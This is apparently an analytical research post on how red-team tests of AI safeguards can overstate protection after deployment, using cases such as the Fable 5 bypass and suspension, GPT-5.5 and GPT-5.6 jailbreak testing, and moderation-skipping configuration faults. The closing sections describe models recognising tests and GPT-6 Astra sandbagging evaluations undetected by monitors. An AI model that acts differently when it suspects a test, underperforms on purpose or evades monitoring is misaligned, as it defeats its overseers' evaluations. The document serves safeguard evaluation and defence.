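This would still overstate how well the monitoring works, because the traffic in a red-team test is almost all attacks. After release, reviewers have to find the same attacks among millions of ordinary conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 accounts, it will produce 1,000 false flags on a service with 10 million accounts. A team that reviews 100 a day would need ten days to check them all, and the attacker might be last in the queue. The developer could make the test more realistic by mixing the red team's sessions into recorded traffic from an older model.

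### Replaying one jailbreak many times

Patching is also harder to test when safeguards are good, because testers may find only one jailbreak. The developer then sees the patching process only once, and the result depends mostly on luck. For such cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating patching separately. The developer edits the jailbreak into several variants and gives each to a different tester. Each tester's progress then shows what might have happened if that person had found the jailbreak.

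This is a sensible way to find out whether a patch blocks only the exact wording that the developer saw or the idea behind it. But the variants all share that idea, so they provide less information than the same number of separate discoveries. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If the results of *n* variants have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

```
n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
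```

independent results. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. The developer would have learned a lot about one family of jailbreaks and very little about the next one that somebody finds.

The replay also doesn't measure how often people find jailbreaks. To estimate risk, the developer has to combine the replay's results with the time testers needed to find the original jailbreak.

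### One month to respond

Some jailbreaks will get past both the test and the daily patches. Under the safety case, the developer then has one month to correct a dangerous deployment. In the simulation behind that limit, novices start their attempts at random times, and each novice's chance of success rises slowly while the safeguards hold. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. Each novice then continues from the progress already made, and the chance of success rises as fast as it would with an unprotected assistant.

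The risk climbs gradually because most novices still have weeks or months of work ahead, so it takes three months to cross the threshold in the paper's example. It then settles at a higher level.

The developer's month begins only when it identifies the rising risk. In the example, this leaves it two months to notice the jailbreak. If noticing takes ten weeks, a developer that uses its full month will be too late.

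The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that anyone can look up. If the risk rises steadily over the three months and publicity triples the daily increase, the risk would cross the threshold after one month, and the developer would have to notice the jailbreak immediately.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and for a cyberattack that takes a weekend it is no protection.

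### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to repair a released model's safeguards in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

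Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter.

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

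#### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic describes the technique as minor. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic believes the technique got some of these requests through but didn't give access to the dangerous capabilities that the classifiers are meant to block.

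The government, by contrast, said the bypass gave Fable Mythos-level capabilities (Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop* (2026)). White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's response. That complaint could be fair even if the bypass itself was harmless.

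Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But some of Anthropic's defenders were mainly objecting to the government licensing AI models, not assessing the bypass. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a secondhand account of CAISI's view.

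Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check, while none of the officials quoted gave technical details. The bypass was therefore probably minor. It doesn't contradict the red-team results, because the testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak and Anthropic had said that narrower ones would exist.

Nolan mentions a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, which would make the case more worrying if true. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. In its two posts, Anthropic doesn't report searching its records for other people using the technique, or say whether its monitoring had flagged Amazon's researchers before Amazon came forward. That last detail would be the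 best available evidence on whether Anthropic notices successful attacks.

Developers and attackers can also disagree about what counts as a success. In a separate case reported by SecurityWeek, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information out of Fable on several sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition is reasonable, but a developer should set its definition before the test and keep to it after release. Otherwise, it can dismiss awkward cases one by one.

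#### The new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the technique now fails in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about variants. A replay test of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe would give better evidence about those variants. With a 1% failure rate, an attacker who keeps trying could still get through, although Anthropic says the information the model gives in those cases may not be detailed enough to help them.

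The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The day after launch, an Anthropic spokesperson had warned that users might see more false alarms as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats (quoted in Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

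A patch may therefore not last. In the invented example, each patch removes a jailbreak permanently, but a developer with annoyed customers may later retrain the classifier to block less. Retraining doesn't have to make old jailbreaks work again, and Anthropic may have just made the classifier more accurate. To find out whether they work again, Anthropic would have to retry them after every update.

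#### Why the 18 days are not a repair time

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic wasn't allowed to restore general access until the government agreed, even if the classifier was ready sooner, and it hasn't published when it finished the work. We therefore can't infer from the 18 days how long Anthropic needs to patch a jailbreak.

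For part of this time, the two sides disagreed about whether there was anything serious to fix. Talks in Washington ended by 16 June with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan also describe earlier disputes over a Pentagon contract and over which foreign companies could use Mythos. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, so Amazon's report can't have been the only reason for the controls.

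According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an official also said the models had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps for several weeks, a condition that no classifier could meet. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, four days before it cleared the better-protected Fable. This makes sense if the government trusted those organisations, but it shows that its decisions didn't depend only on the safeguards.

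Anthropic took at most 21 days to investigate the report, train the new classifier and have CAISI test it, which is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. Amazon's researchers tested the released model, so Anthropic can't have learned of the technique before 9 June, and it announced the classifier on 30 June. But nobody could use Fable for most of that time, so Anthropic wasn't racing against attackers as it would have been with the model still online.

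### Keeping records for 30 days

Anthropic introduced another safeguard with Fable 5 that works only after the fact. Some business customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or answers. For Fable and Mythos, they now had to let it keep both for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that stored data can expose, such as an espionage campaign or an attacker who makes hundreds of slightly different attempts, hoping one works. Automated systems search the data, and a small group of approved staff can read a conversation if, for example, those systems flag it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or must keep it by law.

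Thirty days of records covers every question from an attacker who asks three a day for 20 days. If the attacker instead asks one a day for 60 days, no more than half of the questions are ever on record at once, unless an earlier one was flagged. The simulation also allows two months for noticing a jailbreak, and a developer that learns of one after 60 days can search only the last 30 for other people who used it.

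A short red-team exercise can hardly test this kind of monitoring. Even with thousands of hours of testing, if many people share those hours over a few weeks, few accounts will have a month of history to search. To test it, the developer would need some testers to attack slowly, from the same accounts, for at least as long as the retention period.

Customers disliked the policy, and Anthropic relaxed it within three months. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days of retention as the default in November, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* slightly overstates the change. Eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

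The live classifiers still apply to the exempt customers, but Anthropic can't compare their requests from week to week if it hasn't kept them. A developer that tests its monitoring with full records should therefore not assume the result holds for these accounts. Attackers can't easily get such an exemption, though they might steal an exempt customer's key. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. That system would need its own test, with attacks spread over weeks.

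### How long repairs have taken

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a much faster repair, made within one business day of the company hearing about the problem. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An outsider who combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent could have controlled the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time in CAISI's demonstration.

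| Event | Time taken | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent flaws, 2025 | One business day from the report | The fix |
| Fable 5 bypass, 2026 | At most 21 days from the report | Investigation, a new classifier, outside tests and negotiations |
| Fable 5 shutdown, 2026 | Under five hours from the directive | Removing access for everyone |

The one-day repair is weak evidence of how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. CAISI had found a way for an outsider to attack the user, whereas a jailbreak lets the user get harmful help. The attack also relied on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct in the code without retraining a classifier and checking how many harmless requests it now blocks. And the one day is counted from CAISI's report. CAISI attacked the released product, so others may have been able to exploit the flaws before then.

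The shutdown supports one assumption in the safety case, that a developer can restrict access quickly if nothing else works. Anthropic did so in an evening, but it also cut off all its legitimate users. A developer will hesitate to do that voluntarily over a jailbreak whose severity is in dispute.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to decide how fast to respond. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This suits fast attacks better than a fixed month, but the promise sets no deadline for finishing the deployment.

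Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise responding to jailbreaks before release. A developer could give its staff a jailbreak they haven't seen and time how long they take to produce a patch that blocks its variants without too many false alarms. It could also hide the jailbreak in ordinary traffic and start timing at the first harmful answer, so that the measurement includes how long staff take to notice it.

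## When are the deployed safeguards weaker than the tested ones?

Developers keep changing their safeguards up to launch and afterwards. Many changes make attacks harder, so an older red-team result understates the protection in deployment. But a new product, a more lenient classifier or a class of privileged accounts can leave an attacker facing weaker safeguards than the testers did.

### Last-minute changes

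UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before the model's release in April 2026. OpenAI reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long, multi-step sessions. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault.

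The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had replaced by launch. OpenAI made its changes after seeing the attack, so evading the released version would probably take more than six hours. But UK AISI couldn't confirm this, and nobody has published how much harder the released version was to evade.

OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside experts, and it says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from these campaigns. OpenAI reports UK AISI's test separately, so this doesn't show that the launch version blocked the institute's jailbreak, although OpenAI presumably tried to block it.

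Once a developer has adjusted its safeguards to stop a list of known jailbreaks, they should stop everything on the list, however many other attacks would still succeed. Retesting with those jailbreaks therefore shows only that the repairs worked. It can't measure evasion time, which depends on how long an attacker needs to find the next jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues try to limit this problem in their safety case. Their hypothetical developer trains its safeguards on the red team's queries only through the normal patching process, so that the safeguards don't become specialised to the red team's strategies.

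A method biologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks red teams miss. If two teams work separately and find 12 and 10 jailbreaks, with 3 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 3 = 40. The developer can block all 19 distinct jailbreaks the teams found and truthfully report a perfect score on them, but about 21 others remain unless the repairs also stop some of those. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

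#### The same pattern with GPT-5.6

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a model's safeguards are on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best jailbreak. It completed 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

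UK AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the ones it reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The 0% result is good against one attack, but UK AISI's repeated successes are much better evidence of how the safeguards would do against a new one. UK AISI had detailed information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer.

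For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods separately from new rounds of automated attacks.

#### When one layer gets weaker

A developer that relies on tests of an older model may also overestimate the protection in a newer one, because individual layers of safeguards sometimes get worse even when the whole stack improves. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, which may well be true of the whole stack. But on difficult cybersecurity prompts drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's policy 7.2% of the time, up from 3.6% for GPT-5.4. On artificial prompts, GPT-5.5 did very slightly better than GPT-5.4.

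A developer that tested GPT-5.5's refusals couldn't assume that those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol were at least as strong. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe test prompts, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, 1.1% instead of 8.3%. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the percentages don't show how often the models make these errors in ordinary use.

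### The same model in several products

An attacker can choose which product to attack. If one model is available through three products, the evasion time for the model is the shortest of the three:

```
E_deployed(r) = min( E_A(r), E_B(r), E_C(r) )
```

A red-team test gives a conservative estimate of protection only if it covers the product whose safeguards are easiest to evade. Suppose a model is deployed in three products, and evading the safeguards takes 40 hours in two of them and 3 hours in the third. A red team that tests only the first two will report 40 hours, but an attacker who knows about the third needs only 3. Averaging over all three products would give about 28 hours, which isn't the actual time for any of them.

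In 2025, UK AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's products that, according to OpenAI, let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the faults and said that testing the products from end to end had been especially useful. It didn't say which products were affected or for how long.

Such a fault can remove the most important layer of protection. When experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, they sometimes got past the model's own refusals, but the safety reasoner identified the high-priority jailbreaks. In a product where those conversations never reached the reasoner, the attackers would have succeeded, even though a red team using a correctly configured test system would have reported that the safeguards held.

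The GPT-5.6 tests may have missed flaws in the deployed safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations used a custom interface that OpenAI says "mirrors product behavior". They could also see the safety reasoner's thinking and the classifiers' labels, which helped them look for weaknesses. But testing through a custom interface can't reveal a mistake that OpenAI made only in ChatGPT or the ordinary API.

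#### Intended differences

Safeguards sometimes differ between products by design. OpenAI gave its activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to Luna, the least expensive of the three models. A test of Sol therefore doesn't show how hard it is to evade Luna's safeguards. The difference may be reasonable, since OpenAI matches the safeguards to what each model can do.

Test results can also be less informative when the deployed model runs with different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats safety results for the ordinary version as strong proxies for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the results. The same jailbreak might be equally easy to find in both versions but get better answers from Pro.

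When one model blocks a request, another may still answer it. If GPT-5.6 blocks a request in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user can retry it on a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 automatically passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5. A test that counts only the first model's answers will miss any from the second, though the second model's answers should be less dangerous.

Companies also have to deploy their safeguards separately on other firms' cloud services, and someone has to configure each deployment correctly. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was available first on Anthropic's own platforms, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as it could. The delay shows that these deployments are separate, but it isn't evidence that protection is weaker on those clouds.

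Contracts add another difference, since monitoring that searches weeks of records can't cover customers who are exempt from data retention.

### Verified accounts

Trusted access gives verified users more permissive safeguards, and Astra's results on exploit tasks showed that the difference can be large. Someone who steals, borrows or fraudulently obtains a verified account therefore avoids much of the protection that the red team tested on ordinary accounts.

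OpenAI has taken some precautions. Individuals can join Trusted Access for Cyber after verifying their identity, but they have to turn on Advanced Account Security to keep access to the company's most capable cyber models. Otherwise they go back to default access. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Its biology programme admits only vetted organisations and also considers how they plan to use the model.

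Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

Stronger login security should stop some thieves, but it doesn't stop a verified user who intends harm or an employee who lets somebody else use the organisation's access. The cases of stolen API keys described earlier show that attackers can take over legitimate access, but not how often they take over trusted access.

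Even a few such cases can matter when the ordinary safeguards are strong. Suppose an attacker needs 900 hours with an ordinary account and 30 with a verified one, and attackers are willing to work for 240 hours on average, as in the earlier examples. If nobody has a verified account, 2.4% of the attempts that would have lasted long enough without safeguards still do. If 1 attacker in 100 has one, 3.2% do, so the risk is more than a third higher than we would estimate from testing only ordinary accounts.

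On the other hand, a verified user has given the company a name, which an attacker may not want to do. The red team's result for ordinary accounts doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get a verified account or how much the attacker could then do with it, so the developer needs to estimate both separately.

### Safeguards that developers relax after launch

Developers often launch a model with strict safeguards and relax them later. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It calls this a deliberately conservative start and plans to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users while keeping the safeguards robust. If a red team tests the strict version, its results may overstate the protection months later.

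Anthropic has published details of several such changes. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

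| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable's safeguards | Likely effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New classifier aimed at the technique that Amazon had reported | Harder to use that technique |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier, with about 85% fewer fallbacks | Unknown |
| September | Fable 5.1 permits searches for software vulnerabilities | Easier to find vulnerabilities |

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the biology safeguards got weaker. Suppose the old classifier stopped 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one stops 1,500 of those. If the 1,500 include all 10 harmful requests, the public has lost no protection. If they include only 5, the other 5 now reach Fable 5, but fallbacks still fall by 85%.

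Protection depends on how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, especially disguised ones. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology, but gives no miss rate. It rewrote the rules that define permitted and forbidden content, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier, rather than only lowering a threshold. A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones.

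There is still reason to expect some loss of protection if Anthropic shrinks the safety margin built into its classifiers. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, which get an attacker only material within the margin and nothing dangerous. With a smaller margin, an attacker starts closer to the dangerous material. The attacker could also try to disguise a harmful request as one of the many medical and educational questions that the new rules allow, whereas the launch rules were likely to block even an ordinary biology question.

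#### Changing what counts as harmful

Developers sometimes change their rules as well as their classifiers. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said in a post that it aimed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. It also blocked a large share of simpler vulnerability searches as part of the safety margin, and warned that the classifiers might change over time.

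According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5, partly because users can now use it to search for vulnerabilities. The model is still not allowed to develop exploits for them. In June, Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities. With Fable 5.1, they might not have needed one for much of that work.

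A comparison between the June and September safeguards could therefore go wrong in two ways. If testers apply the June rules to both, they will count answers that the September rules permit as failures. If they apply each version's own rules, they may find no more jailbreaks in September even though the model gives attackers more help. Anthropic can reasonably argue that help available from many other models adds little risk, but that argument is about capability and doesn't show that the safeguards are as hard to evade as before.

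Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers such changes under claim C3, that the developer will maintain or improve its safeguards throughout the deployment. They support this claim with the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. In the Fable example, however, the developer itself changed the safeguards, for a good commercial and scientific reason. Each such change requires new evidence that the old test is still conservative.

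### More people with more time

Safeguards can also give less protection after launch without changing at all, simply because many more people are looking for jailbreaks and sharing them.

Assume that each hour of searching has the same small chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and that it takes m hours on average. After H hours in total, the chance that somebody has found one is

```
1 − e^(−H/m)
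```

Suppose m, the mean time to find a universal jailbreak, is 2,000 hours for skilled testers. Twenty testers who each work 40 hours have a 33% chance of finding one between them, so the developer will probably see none before launch. After launch, 10,000 hobbyists each spend one hour a week looking. Even if they are only a tenth as productive per hour as the testers, together they have a 39% chance of finding a jailbreak in the first week and an 86% chance within four weeks.

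The formula overstates the risk if the hobbyists all try the same ideas, and it leaves out patches and bans. But it shows how a public jailbreak can appear soon after a clean pre-launch result, even if the developer correctly measured how hard the search is for one person.

For GPT-5.6, whether attackers share their jailbreaks may matter more than how many attackers there are. UK AISI's experts often succeeded within hours, so a few skilled outsiders might too. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that having to find a new jailbreak for each exchange would make an attacker's progress slow and expensive. Anyone with a copy of a universal jailbreak avoids that problem.

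Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks includes a score for how easily attackers could obtain them. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on this measure, and one that is already public gets the full score. A jailbreak can therefore become more severe when somebody posts it, even if the safeguards and the model haven't changed.

The danger from a jailbreak can also shrink over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw that month would have been rated severe if no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. An old red-team result may therefore overstate how hard the safeguards are to evade, even as the potential harm from evading them shrinks.

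### A model that recognises the test

Even with the same safeguards and the same attackers, a result can mislead if the model refuses more often because it recognises the test.

Evaluators have measured how often models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo found such signs in 16% of samples, while UK AISI found them in 3.2% in one evaluation and 9% in another.

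All these rates come from alignment tests, which examine whether the model itself deceives people or sabotages their work, not from tests in which people try to get harmful help past the safeguards. The rates also vary greatly with the setup. Apollo's comparison for GPT-5.6 gives 43% for a GPT-5.5 version, almost twice the figure in the GPT-5.5 system card. Because the rates count only what the model writes down, a lower rate could mean, as Apollo notes, that the model recognises fewer tests or that it reveals less of what it recognises.

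As a rough calculation, suppose a model recognises 16% of red-team attempts as tests and refuses all of those, including ones it would have answered for a real user. If recognition is unrelated to how good an attempt is, testers need 1/0.84, or about 1.2, times as many attempts as attackers to succeed. At 52%, the rate Apollo found in one test of deliberate underperformance by GPT-5.5, they would need about 2.1 times as many. The true effect on a safeguard test could be close to zero, because testers' jailbreak attempts look much like those of real attackers.

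Clymer and colleagues rely partly on this similarity. They also argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that would lead it to help novices cause a disaster. That is a good reason to doubt that a model would feign safety so it could help attackers later. But even without a hidden goal, a model could be more careful whenever a conversation resembles a test.

Their other reason, that models in 2025 seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably, is now weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. The tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can do this, but not that it tends to. In other alignment tests, Astra followed safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

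Test recognition mainly affects refusals, because a separate classifier scores text the same way whether or not the main model detects a test. (An activation classifier might be an exception, since it reads the main model's internal activity.) The problem is more serious for a developer that relies heavily on refusals. OpenAI says it concentrated on the surrounding safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own resistance for Astra.

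## Should testers attack the full system, and what should they report?

A developer can have expert red-teamers attack one safeguard at a time or the full product that users get. Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) recommend doing both in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. Their paper is an argument about research priorities, not an experiment.

The model is the neural network, the product is the application that people use, and the system also includes the monitoring, engineers and users around the product. An attack that works on the model may fail against the system because someone notices it and closes the attacker's account.

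### What separate tests show

An expert who attacks a single classifier can try more inputs per hour than one who attacks the full system, and knows which safeguard failed when an input gets through. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider who gets no answer can't easily tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model declined it or the user interface cut off the reply.

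But separate results don't show how well two safeguards work together. If refusal training fails to stop 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a classifier misses 100 of the same 1,000, those totals don't show how many prompts get past both.

| Which prompts the classifier misses | Prompts that get past both |
|---|---|
| The same 100 that the model answers | 100 |
| A random tenth of all the prompts | About 10 |
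| Only prompts that the model refuses | 0 |

The separate tests give the same two numbers in every case, even though the classifier adds no protection in the first. This is why Wang and colleagues want developers to check whether their safeguards catch and miss the same things.

Testing both safeguards together would give the right total, but the developer might not learn which safeguard to improve. The developer can get both results by running every safeguard on every prompt, even after one has blocked it, and recording each verdict. This takes more computing power but no extra work from the testers.

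This works for a fixed list of prompts. But rewording a request to get past the model's refusals may make the classifier more or less likely to flag it, so experts still need to attack the model and classifier together.

### What only the full product shows

Some faults exist only in the connections between safeguards. For example, UK AISI found routes in OpenAI's products that bypassed moderation entirely, though the classifiers may have been working perfectly.

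Finding such a fault doesn't always take an expert. A tester can try each product with prompts that the safeguards normally block and see whether any get an answer. If a whole product lacks moderation, one prompt may reveal it. If each conversation has an independent 2% chance of skipping moderation, 150 prompts sent in separate conversations have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The developer can repeat this check after every change without using much of the experts' month.

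Parts of a system that are harmless separately can also become dangerous when tools combine them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that can safely create and save a sensitive image. An email tool is also mostly safe, but emailing that image to certain people would do harm. Testing the image generator and the email tool separately could miss this risk.

In 2024, two nonprofits, CDT and Data & Society, gave the US government a more specific version of this advice. If a developer plans to release a model with a filter, the red team should test it with that filter. If the model will have web search or software that lets it take long sequences of actions by itself, the red team should test it with those too.

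They also describe a limit on what the developer can test. Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Tests of the developer's own products are then weak evidence about the customer's application. The customer has to test that application, and the developer needs to explain that its own results may no longer apply.

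#### Should bans count as a defence?

Wang and colleagues argue that testers should attack the full system. If a provider can ban users and patch jailbreaks, an attack that needs unlimited queries isn't realistic. They also expect bans to prevent a lot of harm if a small proportion of users send most of the harmful requests.

That is a good argument about the total amount of misuse. Suppose 100 users would send 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests in a month, and the provider bans them all halfway through. If they send requests at a steady rate and don't come back, this prevents 4,500 requests, or 45% of the total. But if the most dangerous request comes from someone who asks only once, the bans don't prevent it. The paper likewise limits its claim to harms that build up over many requests.

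A cap on queries also makes a test less conservative. If testers can send only 1,000 queries and find nothing, the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can replace banned accounts and send 100,000. The cap is realistic only if the provider can enforce it across all of an attacker's accounts.

Testers can also attack the monitoring. Like Redwood Research, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the red team a harmful task to complete without being noticed. A team that gets every answer but sets off an alarm in the first hour has beaten the classifiers but not the monitoring. The developer should report both results, because the two safeguards affect different attackers.

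I would have the experts spend most of their month attacking the refusals and classifiers together, with bans turned off and every safeguard's result recorded. The simple check for missing moderation should cover every product. The ban evaluation can run separately, and a few testers with ordinary accounts can check whether bans happen when the developer expects them to.

### Researchers who could lose their accounts

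Outsiders already test released products and have found many jailbreaks. They risk suspension, because trying to get forbidden answers usually breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can interrupt a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

They say some researchers respond by studying less dangerous problems, or by waiting to see how a company treats somebody else. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues, which are good evidence that the problem exists but don't show how many researchers it affects.

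The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so the company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or it could keep its normal enforcement and offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

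Appeals seem more useful than exemptions for measuring protection. A researcher with an exempt account never faces a ban, so the test omits the effect of bans, as a developer's own test does when bans are turned off. A researcher who loses an account and gets it back can report how many requests they made before the ban and which answers they had already received. A few dozen cases would give outsiders some data on how quickly the company bans people. The appeals would have to be fast, though, or researchers would still be afraid to start testing.

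Companies give some testers access, as OpenAI did with UK AISI and Anthropic does in its bounty programme, but the company decides who takes part. Longpre and colleagues consider researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because a company can favour people who share its values.

### What official guidance asks for

Draft US guidelines address test conditions, but they are voluntary. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends checking whether a well-resourced red team can misuse a model "in a realistic deployment context". It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product.

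NIST doesn't define "realistic" as concretely as CDT and Data & Society did, so a developer could argue that a special test interface is close enough to the product, even though testing through it would miss a fault that exists only in the product.

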